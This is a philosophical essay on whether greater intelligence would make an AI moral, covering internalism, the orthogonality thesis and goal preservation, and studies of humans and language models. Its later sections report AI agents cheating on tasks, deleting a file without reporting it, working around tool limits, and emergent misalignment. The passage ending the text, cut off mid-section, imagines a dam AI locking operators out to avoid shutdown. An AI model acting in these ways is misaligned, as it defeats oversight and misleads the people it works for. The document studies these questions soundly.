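Some internalists are making a claim about psychology rather than about words. Eggers writes in *The motivation argument and motivational internalism* that Hume seems to have been making psychological observations, unlike most of the philosophers who now use his argument. Prinz also treats internalism as a psychological thesis, arguing that moral judgements consist of emotional attitudes, which motivate people. If he is right, we can expect people who make moral judgements to be somewhat moved by them. But his evidence comes from human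 beings, and an agent without human emotions might state the same moral conclusions without feeling anything.

An internalist has a better reply to Dung. If the unmoved agent does not really judge that killing is wrong, it is missing some knowledge, and a superintelligence should not have such a gap. Some philosophers, including John McDowell, think that anyone who fully perceived the moral features of a situation would be moved by them. But a dealer could know exactly how much the buyer will lose, how he will feel, and what a virtuous person would do in her place. If she still fails to perceive something, the failure need not make her predictions or plans any worse, so her intelligence gives no reason to think that she perceives it.

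### Whether a rational agent is more than an intelligent one

Smith's version of internalism holds that moral judgements motivate people who are practically rational. It avoids Dung's objection at first, because it allows that a dealer can sincerely judge the lie wrong without being moved, but counts her as irrational if she does. Smith thinks that judging an act right means believing that one would want oneself to do it if one were fully rational. A dealer who believes this about telling the truth but has no desire to tell it has desires that do not fit her beliefs.

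The philosopher Adina Roskies objects that this claim may be trivial. If being practically rational just means wanting to do what one judges best, then moral judgements move practically rational people by definition. Smith can reply that he is describing a real failing. Someone who concludes that she has overwhelming reason to stop smoking, but feels no inclination to stop, seems incoherent whether or not we call her irrational.

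But intelligence does not require this kind of coherence. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who formulated the orthogonality thesis, uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it in a "normatively thicker" sense. He argues that even if moral facts necessarily motivate everyone who fully understands them, an agent could be superb at choosing means yet lack some faculty needed to understand those facts fully. A van dealer whose desires do not fit her moral beliefs can still sell many vans. The mismatch would hinder her only if she wanted to be moral, or wanted her desires to fit those beliefs.

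The dealer might not even be incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone could judge an act right without judging that she has any reason to do it. She could agree that lying is wrong and deny that this gives *her* a reason to tell the truth, much as a foreigner can agree that something is against local custom and see no reason to avoid it. Smith would say that she has misunderstood what "wrong" means. Dung's objection then applies again, because we would be refusing to call her conclusion a moral judgement, and she would still sell the buyer a car with a failing gearbox.

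## The claim that a superintelligence would be good because it is intelligent

Some people expect a superintelligence to behave well without anyone having to make it do so. Kornai pinned this hope on Gewirth's proof, but the general idea does not depend on any one derivation of morality. A mind far better than ours at finding things out, the thought goes, would also find out how it ought to act, and would then act that way. As an argument, it runs:

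1. There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone wants.
2. A superintelligence would know them.
3. Knowing them would give it some motive to act on them.
4. That motive would outweigh its other motives.
5. So a superintelligence would act morally.

The conclusion follows, but it needs all four premises. Someone who thinks each premise is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should give all four together only about a 41% chance of being true. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls a similar combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order": moral truths must exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and any such agent that learns them must act on them. The last condition is much stronger than motivational internalism, which implies only that the agent would have some motive to act.

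Premise 1 is moral realism, and Dung reports that about 65% of metaethicists in the 2020 PhilPapers survey accepted it or leaned towards it. But Dung adds that realists are more likely than other philosophers to be externalists, who reject premise 3. Kant would have rejected premise 2 for a being that had only skill at reasoning.

### Why a moral realist might expect it

Moral realists can defend premise 2 by comparing morality with mathematics. A machine clever enough to take over the world would have to know calculus, and it would be odd if it could work out such abstract truths but miss the moral ones. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, yet some of them have reasoned their way to caring about strangers and animals. A realist can add that imagining a brilliant machine that wants only paperclips proves little, because we can also imagine a brilliant biologist who denies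 evolution, even though we expect such biologists to be rare.

The biologist is a poor comparison because her repeated bad predictions about fossils and bacteria would give her a reason to change her mind. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips could get every prediction right. Mathematicians can also catch an error by deriving a contradiction from it, but Street's ideally coherent Caligula never contradicts himself.

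Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, uses the term "natural alignment" for the possibility that AI will come to share human moral values without being forced to. If moral truths are like theorems, humans, AIs and extraterrestrials could all discover the same ones, and Sekatskaya thinks there would be "a decent chance" of agreement. Agreement would not be certain, because nobody knows what the moral truths are or how anyone discovers them. Sekatskaya also points out that recognising an obligation does not force anyone to fulfil it, so this account does not go as far as premise 4.

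Natural alignment might also come about without moral truths. Sharks and dolphins separately evolved similar bodies because both move through water. Similarly, any intelligent social beings might adopt a rule against killing members of their own group, since groups without one tend to die out. But such a rule protects only members, and a superintelligence that no longer needed humans might not count them as members. It might also be able to delete the rule from its own code.

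Sekatskaya answers with a thought experiment about a pill that would make people stop caring about babies. People who care about babies would refuse it, even for a reward, and an AI that identified with its moral values would likewise refuse to delete those values. This is plausible, but a machine devoted to making paperclips would also refuse a change that would make it kind. The example explains why an agent might keep good values it already has, but it doesn't explain why intelligence would give it any. Sekatskaya also thinks that AIs will not keep human values voluntarily if people use those values to control them by force.

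*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls stories about paperclip-making superintelligences highly unrealistic because they separate intelligence from values. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". That may be true, but the values need not be moral. For example, a spider's skill at building webs is closely tied to its need to eat flies, which harms the flies.

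### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which nearly every point stands for a possible agent. However intelligent an AI is, its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. There are a few exceptions, such as a very simple system that might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, or an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid and would soon lose its intelligence.

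Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, so his thesis is compatible with moral realism. He argues that it also does not depend on Hume's theory of motivation. Even if some beliefs can motivate an agent by themselves, the agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, which would make premise 4 false. Or it might be extremely intelligent and never acquire those beliefs, which would make premise 2 false. It might also be so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires.

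*The domain of orthogonality* objects that if moral truths motivate whoever knows them, a large part of Bostrom's graph of possible agents must be empty. This is right if every highly intelligent agent would know those truths and the resulting motive would always outweigh its other motives. Otherwise, the objection may rule out only agents that fully understand morality and are not motivated by it at all.

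Stuart Armstrong defends a slightly narrower thesis in *General purpose intelligence*. It excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated for any agent to use. He argues that a critic who thinks no highly intelligent agent could have the goal of making paperclips must also believe that a society that badly wanted to build one would fail, even with a million years and enormous resources. It would have to fail even if its engineers knew that their machines tended to become moral and did everything they could to prevent it.

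Armstrong's best argument concerns an oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions and does so accurately. Suppose engineers connect it to an AI of ordinary human ability whose goal is to make paperclips. This AI lists possible plans, asks the oracle how many paperclips each would produce, and carries out the best one. Together they would pursue paperclips with superhuman skill. To reject this conclusion, a critic has to say that nobody could build an oracle, or that it would stop working when someone with the wrong goal used it. The pair would make just as many paperclips even if the critic denied that they count as a single intelligent agent.

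Armstrong also made a weaker argument, claiming that the thesis is trivially true of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. A reader of his draft pointed out that AIXI can maximise only a reward signal it receives, not any goal about the outside world, and Armstrong accepted the correction.

A reader also suggested that agents might need "philosophical ability" to improve themselves beyond a certain point, and that this ability might lead them all to the same goal. Armstrong asked why this was more plausible than the same claim about mathematical ability. The reader answered that philosophers dislike arbitrariness, and that an ideal philosopher might find every goal arbitrary except seeking pleasure and avoiding pain. But avoiding arbitrary beliefs helps an agent achieve whatever it wants, while giving up an arbitrary goal usually does not. The suggestion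 could still be true, but it restates premises 2 to 4 without a new argument for them.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

The usual argument that AI could wipe out humanity combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that "intelligence" means different things in the two claims. An AI that escaped human control would need general intelligence, which covers everything the human mind can do, including reflecting on goals. But the orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching goals the agent already has. If so, the conclusion does not follow.

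Müller and Cannon give the example of a vastly improved program for Go. Existing programs can beat any human player but are no danger to anyone, because they consider nothing beyond the board. A dangerous program would have to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They ask why a program that could think of these things could not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go. An adult who plays chess with a child can see that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and may let the child win.

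Häggström replies that the program could consider this thought without accepting it. Intelligence includes the ability to reject falsehoods, so a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is green cheese. If "better" means "leading to more wins at Go", then it is false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins. But a realist will say that "better" also has a meaning that does not depend on the program's goal. Häggström's other reply allows for this, since the program might agree that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, or reduce the total amount of pleasure in the world, and still care only about Go.

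Müller and Cannon consider whether an AI could have moral insight without moral motivation. They think this claim would need a substantial defence, and they ask whether a superintelligence without motivation would be dangerous at all. But the Go program is motivated to win. Anyone who worries about it has to show only that moral insight might not motivate this program enough, not that moral insight never motivates. Müller and Cannon are right that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, but it does not follow that it would change them.

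### Whether moral learning comes with other learning

The philosopher Peter Railton offers a more psychological reason for hope. If engineers built a general intelligence first and added ethics afterwards, somebody could remove the ethics and leave the intelligence intact. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), Railton suggests that the two may instead develop together, so that removing one would seriously damage the other. Infants learn that other people have aims and beliefs of their own because they have to predict what those people will do. By age three or four, children question rules they think are harmful or unfair, even when someone in authority made them.

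Railton also cites research on psychopaths, who have a reputation for cold rationality but tend to control their impulses badly and to misjudge what will go wrong for them. He grants that some manipulative people are intelligent and successful, but argues that they exploit communities they could not have built, and that cooperative communities learn more. For example, self-driving cars that pooled their data would learn to drive more safely than cars that each used its data for its own advantage.

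Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers and have no interest in acting on them. This is a good answer to Müller and Cannon, but Railton means an ability not only to detect what matters morally but also to respond appropriately. If that ability came with general intelligence, good behaviour would too.

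Railton's evidence does not show that a superintelligence would be good because it is intelligent. Infants learn to model other minds, but swindlers are also good at this. Cooperation may well help a community to learn, but a thousand copies of one AI could share everything with each other without caring about humans, or cooperate with humans only as long as it was useful. Railton claims only that there *could* be a deep connection, and as Dung notes, his view allows for an immoral superintelligence.

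Dung thinks that to refute the orthogonality thesis, someone would have to show that an agent cannot learn certain skills unless it has certain final goals. Reinforcement learning gives some evidence that skills do not depend on goals in this way. Engineers choose a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does, and the system learns to get high scores. This works for nearly any reward function, provided that the rewards are not too rare. For example, some systems trained to play video games have learned to collect points by going round in circles indefinitely, which raises the score but serves no other purpose. Dung leaves open whether engineers could use just any reward function to train a system with all the abilities of a superintelligence. The final goals of systems trained in other ways are also harder to identify.

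### Why an agent might keep its goals

Suppose an AI whose only final goal is to make paperclips wonders whether to protect ecosystems instead. As Häggström explains, it needs some standard for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips that would result. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it will keep the goal it has. Bostrom concludes that agents with almost any final goal have a reason to preserve it, though they will often revise their plans for achieving it.

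The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not rise above its narrow view. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must have been something like making paperclips until a worthier goal turned up, rather than simply making as many as possible. He later conceded that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable goal of making paperclips, which would be false if the Tall Order were true.

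People do change their deepest goals. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as the drives for food and oxygen, which we do not revise. But hunger strikers show that even a basic drive does not always determine what a person does. Häggström's explanation is better. He thinks people are flexible partly because they do not know clearly what they want. If he is right, the argument for goal preservation applies only to agents with definite goals, and a superintelligence might not have any. If its goals were vague or conflicting, it could change them as people do, though not necessarily for the better.

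Even an agent with a definite goal may have a reason to change it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI whose goal is to make paperclips and which promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Once she has done so, rewarding her would only waste resources, so the AI would break its promise. Alice foresees this and treats it badly. But if the AI visibly rewrites its goals so that it hates breaking promises, she can trust it, and it may end up with more paperclips than if it had kept its original goal. Gauthier's trader needed a disposition to keep her word even when cheating would benefit her, and this AI can give itself that disposition by rewriting its goals.

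An agent has a reason to change its goal only if the change serves its old goal, other agents' behaviour matters to it, and those agents can see at least part of what it wants. Miller and colleagues therefore distinguish two theses, and their examples count only against the first. Strong orthogonality holds that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal in *every* environment. Weak orthogonality holds only that for nearly every such pair there is *some* environment where the combination is possible.

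An AI that is by far the most powerful agent does not need to impress anyone and can keep its original goal. One with a few powerful rivals will probably adjust its goals somewhat. If many equally matched AIs compete for scarce resources, any that fall slightly behind may not survive, and those that do survive may all end up with nearly the same goals.

But this convergence has little to do with moral truth. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one of them could rewrite its goals so that it would hate to accept less than $80, and the other would probably give in. An AI would also do better to fake a change of goals than to make one, if it could get away with it. A superintelligence that had nothing to fear from humans would have no reason of this kind to start caring about them.

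### Possible goals and likely goals

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people often slide from the claim that a superintelligence could have terrible goals to the claim that it probably will, or even to the claim that intelligence and goals are unrelated. The word "orthogonal" encourages this, since many people take it to mean "uncorrelated". In an informal online poll, 14 of 16 people took the orthogonality thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have at most an extremely weak relationship. With different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is possible.

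A superintelligence picked at random from all the possible ones would almost certainly have goals that are bad for humans. But engineers do not pick at random, and nearly all of them want to build something that will not wipe out the world. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that language models already understand morality well enough to be much less likely to exploit a badly worded instruction. These reasons to expect better goals than a random choice would give rest mainly on what developers want and how they train their systems, so they do not show that a system would become good just by becoming more intelligent.

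Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values, and he never claimed that all goals are equally likely. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes his thesis to mean only that great intelligence does not guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare. On this reading, the thesis is a reason for developers not to be extremely confident about a new system's goals before they release it, but it does not establish how likely bad goals are. Armstrong expected the range of likely goals to narrow as people learned more about how developers would build such systems.

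Other possibilities lie between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. Häggström, crediting Armstrong, imagines an AI's final goal changing over time until it settles. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the AI could settle on almost any goal, and if the Tall Order is true, it will always settle on the one true morality. But there might instead be a handful of stable goals, some good for humans and some disastrous, and each AI would drift towards the one closest to its original goal. More intelligence might then move an AI to one of these stable goals, but which one would depend on the goals its developers gave it.

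## Whether more intelligent people and language models behave better

Studies of people and language models can show whether intelligence usually goes with better behaviour, but not whether rationality requires morality. A correlation would not prove that it does, since more intelligent people might, for example, steal less only because they see more clearly that they would get caught. The absence of a correlation would not refute the claim either, because the philosophers who defend it have a fully rational agent in mind, and no study has tested one.

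### Intelligence and crime

In one of the largest studies, Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) followed about 700,000 Swedish men, who took an intelligence test at about 18, when the army called them up. Men with higher scores had fewer convictions for violent crime. The coefficient for intelligence in the statistical model was −0.19, where zero would mean no association, and adjusting for family income and similar childhood circumstances only changed it to −0.18.

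Brothers share more than their parents' income, so the researchers also compared men with their own brothers. Among full brothers the coefficient was −0.10. Nearly half of the association seems to come from things that brothers share, such as their upbringing and many of their genes. The rest may be an effect of intelligence, or of something else that differs between brothers, such as how well each did at school.

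Teenage offenders have a lower average IQ than other teenagers, and this does not seem to be just because intelligent offenders avoid getting caught. Moffitt and Silva (1988) asked teenagers in Dunedin, New Zealand, in confidence what offences they had committed. Those who admitted to offences the police did not know about had about the same average IQ as those with a police record, and both groups scored below teenagers who had committed few offences. This is good evidence about teenage delinquency, but much weaker evidence about crimes like a bookkeeper diverting money from a pension fund, which takes skill and an opportunity that few people with low test scores ever get.

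Schooling is another complication. To separate its effect from differences between pupils, Lochner and Moretti (2004) used changes in American states' minimum school-leaving ages. An extra year of schooling lowered arrests by about 11%. Much of this effect may come from self-interest, because people who earn more lose more by going to prison.

It is also unclear whether the pattern continues among the most intelligent people. Schwartz and colleagues (2015) studied 21,513 Finnish men born in 1987 and found that offending fell fairly steadily as intelligence scores rose, with some signs of a bend at both extremes. Oleson, in *Criminal Genius* (2016), surveyed 465 members of a high-IQ society, who admitted to rather more offences than a comparison group. This is weak evidence, because the members were volunteers and people who join such societies may not be typical of intelligent people. But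 the large register studies include few people with such high scores, and no one comparable to a superintelligence.

### Cooperation when it pays and when it doesn't

Laboratory games make it easier to separate morality from prudence, because the experimenter controls what each choice is worth. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) gave students a test of abstract reasoning and, without telling them, sorted them into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring group. Students then played the prisoner's dilemma for money with others in their group. After every round there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner, so a player who cheated could lose a good deal of future cooperation.

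Both groups started out cooperating at similar rates. With practice, the higher-scoring group came close to full cooperation, while cooperation in the other group declined. But when the researchers lowered the chance of another round to 50%, which made cooperation less valuable, the two groups behaved alike. If the higher scorers had cared more about their partners, they would probably have kept cooperating more than the other group. They seem instead to have been better at recognizing when cooperation benefited them and at avoiding mistakes that undermined it.

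Jones (2008) found a similar pattern in repeated prisoner's dilemmas run at American universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average SAT score. This comparison is rougher because universities differ in much besides their students' test scores.

An experiment by Burks and colleagues (2009), with about 1,000 trainee truck drivers, comes closer to Gauthier's problem of the trader whose partner has already sent the goods. One player decided whether to trust the other with money, and the other then decided how much to give back, knowing that no later round would bring reward or punishment. Drivers with better cognitive skills distinguished more sharply between partners who had trusted them and partners who had not. Prudence does not easily explain this, because the second player gains nothing by giving money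 back. But the result is evidence of reciprocity rather than concern for everybody, and a disposition to repay trust does little for people who never had anything to entrust.

### Psychopathy

Psychopaths lack remorse and concern for others, so they are the nearest real equivalent of the amoralist. Psychopathy is almost unrelated to intelligence, although films often portray psychopaths as brilliant. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues (2019) pooled the research on the two and found an average correlation of −0.07, so differences in intelligence would account for about half of one percent of the differences in psychopathy.

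The overall figure also combines opposite tendencies. More intelligent people tended to have slightly more of the interpersonal traits, such as charm and manipulativeness, and slightly less of the emotional coldness. Intelligence had a correlation of −0.13 with antisocial personality disorder, which doctors diagnose largely from a history of breaking rules. If moral learning develops together with other learning, as Railton suggests, we would expect a strong negative relationship, but this one is very weak. Defenders of his suggestion can fairly reply that an intelligence test measures only part of what he means by general intelligence, and that many samples consist of prisoners and so leave out psychopaths who were clever or lucky enough to avoid prison.

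### Moral reasoning and the conduct of ethicists

Perhaps people who reason well about morality behave better, and general intelligence is the wrong thing to measure. Tests of moral reasoning typically present a dilemma, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife, and psychologists score the reasons people give rather than their answers. Stams and colleagues (2006) combined 50 studies that compared juvenile delinquents with other young people. The delinquents scored 0.76 of a standard deviation lower on average, so roughly three-quarters of the other young people scored above the average delinquent.

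This relationship is much stronger than any between crime and IQ, and the researchers concluded that it did not merely reflect intelligence or social background. But it need not mean that better reasoning causes better conduct. The gap was larger among young people in custody, where living under prison rules may change how someone talks about right and wrong. A boy who already steals also has a motive to find reasons that excuse it.

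Professional ethicists have spent years doing what the derivations from Gewirth's to Parfit's require of a rational agent. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) found that ethicists behaved no better overall than other professors. They surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 151 professors in other subjects about matters such as voting, giving to charity, donating blood and keeping in touch with their mothers. Where they could, they checked the answers against voting records and similar evidence.

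Of the ethicists, 60% thought it morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45% of other philosophers and only 19% of the other professors. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of other philosophers and 45% of the other professors, differences small enough to be due to chance. Ethicists had evidently been persuaded by arguments against eating meat without changing their diets much. In an earlier study, Schwitzgebel (2009) found that obscure ethics books were about 50% more likely to be missing from academic libraries than comparable philosophy books on other subjects.

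The behavior of ethicists cannot show how studying ethics affects a person, since people who worry about their own conduct may be drawn to ethics in the first place. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) avoided this problem by assigning 1,332 students to read and discuss an article on either charity or the ethics of eating meat. They then obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of purchases in both groups included meat. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45% for the students who had discussed meat and stayed at 52% for the others.

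So moral argument can change what people do. In this case the change was seven percentage points, and the students had to give up little. Some of them had also watched a video, which may have influenced them more than the article did. A knave considering a large theft would have to give up much more to follow a moral argument.

### What language models know and what they do

Researchers can ask a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, thousands of moral questions and then observe how it acts. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues found that many supposed tests of safety ranked models in much the same order as tests of general ability. One of them was ETHICS, a set of questions about whether everyday actions are acceptable. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of many model families, similarly finds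 that larger models come closer to people's answers about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash.

A model can pass tests like these by knowing which answer people expect, as could the van dealer who gives excellent moral advice and lies to her customers. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and found that tests of the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. On one popular test of social bias, the accuracy ranking was closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. So there is no single score for good behaviour that could rise or fall with intelligence.

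Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, separated recognising bad conduct from avoiding it. They measured language models' general knowledge with two exams: MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. In one safety test, the models read records of what an AI system had done and judged whether its conduct was unsafe. Another put the models in invented situations where they could blackmail somebody or leak confidential information. A third tested whether tricks known as jailbreaks could get them to help with forbidden requests.

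*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) instead measured how often models gave up correct answers under misleading pressure. They gave up 31.8% of their correct factual answers and 37.1% of their correct moral ones. In the table, a correlation of +1 would mean that more capable models always did better, and −1 that they always did worse.

| What the models had to do | Number of models | Correlation with capability |
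|---|---|---|
| Tell unsafe records from safe ones | 20 | +0.71 (with MMLU) |
| Complete customer-service tasks | 20 | +0.60 |
| Avoid blackmail and leaks | 21, later 40 | −0.44, later −0.16 |
| Refuse jailbroken requests | 21, later 41 | +0.08, later +0.34 |
| Resist misleading factual pressure | 9 | +0.78 |
| Resist misleading moral pressure | 9 | −0.03 |

More capable models were clearly better at spotting misconduct and getting work done, but not clearly better at behaving well. The negative figure for blackmail and leaks is weak evidence that greater intelligence makes models behave worse, because it shrank when Wang and colleagues added newer models and was about zero among the 19 new ones alone. The last two rows cover only nine models, and capability there was measured by accuracy on the factual questions themselves, so its correlation with firmness about facts is not very surprising.

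Good safety scores can also reflect incompetence. In a test of whether models will carry out harmful tasks, Llama-3.1-8B scored as the safest of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, and it was one of the weakest at science. The test counts a failed harmful attempt as safe, so part of the model's score may have come from attempting harmful tasks and failing.

Newer models show a similar gap between capability and safety. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) scores their replies for capability and for how well they avoid physical and social harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on safety. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most capable of the 15 models by a wide margin, but it was barely safer than Kimi K2.6, whose capability score was 1.06 points lower.

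### Changing a model's values while its abilities stay much the same

Comparing different models doesn't show why they behave differently. A better test is to take a single model and change its behavior through fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on chosen examples. If intelligence fixed a model's values, its behavior should be hard to change this way without making the model much more or less intelligent.

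Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. The examples otherwise had nothing to do with ethics. On a set of open-ended questions about unrelated topics, the fine-tuned model gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

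A loss of ability is an unlikely explanation, because two control versions did not turn malicious in this way. One had the same amount of extra training on secure code. The other learned to write the same insecure code, but in examples where the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The second comparison is stronger evidence because only the apparent purpose of the code had changed.

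*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports how three sizes of one model rated themselves on moral matters such as care and loyalty, before and after fine-tuning on a harmful set of trivia questions. Before fine-tuning, the large, medium and small versions averaged −0.36, −0.32 and −0.28, so size made little difference. Afterwards they averaged 0.17, −0.02 and −0.04, with the largest version changing the most. These results give no sign that the values of larger, presumably more intelligent models are harder to corrupt, though three sizes are too few to establish a rule and self-ratings do not measure conduct.

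Fine-tuning works in the other direction too. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a small model that they had trained only to be helpful, and which gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. They then fine-tuned several versions of this model on 1,000 examples each. Half of the examples only taught the model to be helpful. The other half were harmful requests with answers that another model had revised to fit a written set of principles. One set was consequentialist, one was Kantian, one was based on Aristotle's virtues, and one required the model to defer to humans.

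Every version became much safer. Some versions were trained on safety examples only about harassment or only about illegal acts, and even in the worst of these, the rate of harmful answers fell by about 56 percentage points. The versions also took on the outlook they were trained in. The consequentialist versions agreed more with utilitarian statements and less with the idea of following rules regardless of the results, and the Kantian ones did the opposite.

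All of these versions began as the same model and were trained on the same number of examples, built from the same requests, so it is hard to see how differences in intelligence could explain why one came out utilitarian and another Kantian. Anyone who thinks good reasoning leads to a single morality also needs to explain why 500 examples were enough to decide which morality a model would profess. They could reasonably answer that this was a small model, and that they expect minds to converge only at a much higher level of intelligence. But they would then be giving up the claim that ordinary increases in intelligence already bring minds closer to that morality.

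### Cheating by current models

The most recent comparisons concern AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, uses 25 scenarios to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

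Among 20 models, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable models available, so its low rate may look like evidence that intelligence brings honesty. Newer models also cheated less often than older ones from the same company. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5%.

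But the ranking follows the developer at least as closely as it follows ability. Faisal notes that models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, took the top seven places, and that Grok 4.7, from a rival company, cheated in 50.9% of runs. The rates are also imprecise. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, though it sells private evaluations to some of the companies it ranks.

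The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that more capable models tried to cheat neither more nor less often than less capable ones. In its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models had to break into simulated computer systems while following certain rules, and every model tried to cheat some of the time. When asked afterwards, the models called their cheating wrong less than half the time. Some had considered in their written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, and then took it anyway. AISI concludes that this behaviour depends a good deal on how developers train a model, and not just on how capable it is.

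The same model can also behave very differently from one situation to the next, even though its intelligence hasn't changed. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks and found cheating in 33.0% of runs. Strict instructions, with a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, cut this to 8.5%, although four models cheated more. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, let agents see one another's work. In the first round, before there was any work to see, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated.

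Misconduct also takes ability. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Most were cases of what it calls persistence, in which Claude could not finish a task as instructed and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping.

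A less capable model would often have stopped, but only because it could not think of a workaround. Greater intelligence gives a model more ways to finish a job, including ones its user would forbid, so it has to become more scrupulous just to behave as well as before. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the incidents. That is probably true, and it suggests that Claude did not always knowingly disregard a limit. But a careful employee who was unsure whether she could submit a form to a government office would ask.

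### Why safety training spoils the comparison

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, to be honest and to stay within limits, and each company does this differently and changes its methods with every new model. A company that can afford to build a very capable model can usually also afford a large safety team, so capable models might behave better because of the money, even if intelligence makes no difference. Capable models might also behave worse for reasons other than intelligence, since training that rewards a model for finishing hard tasks makes it more capable and may teach it to cheat whenever cheating earns the reward.

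In Wang and colleagues' data, Amazon's Nova Lite and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had similar scores in science, 42.0% and 40.2%, but in the test of harmful tasks Nova Lite scored 0.76 for safety and GPT-4o mini scored 0.31. Across the larger group of models, safety still differed substantially between developers after the researchers controlled for capability. Among models from the same company, the correlation between capability and safety was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and averaged close to zero. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, concludes that fine-tuning for safety reduced agents' weaknesses much more than would be expected from greater capability alone.

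Comparing only models from one company reduces the problem but does not solve it. Anthropic may have changed its safety training as well as made the model more capable between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, so either change could explain the drop in cheating from 14.1% to 4.1%.

A cleaner test would need a series of increasingly capable models that nobody had trained to behave well or badly. Even these models would have learned from human writing, much of it about how people ought to treat one another. If the more capable ones behaved better, they might only be better at imitating the decent people in that writing, so one could not assume that a superintelligence that had learned in some other way would also behave well.

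## Whether an AI bound by a rationally derived morality would be safe for humans

Even if one of the derivations worked and an AI acted on its conclusion, humans would not necessarily be safe. An AI is safe if it is unlikely to do people serious harm, and moral if it does what a correct morality requires. A program that only plays Go is safe but not moral. A moral AI might be dangerous if morality sometimes required it to hurt people or take control away from them.

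Whether such an AI would be safe depends largely on which derivation of morality works. Suppose an AI that runs a large dam correctly concludes that the dam will burst tonight and drown 2,000 people in the valley below unless the AI opens the floodgates. Its operators blame a faulty sensor and are about to switch the AI off and retrain it. The AI can save the valley only by locking them out of the controls.

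### Whom each principle protects

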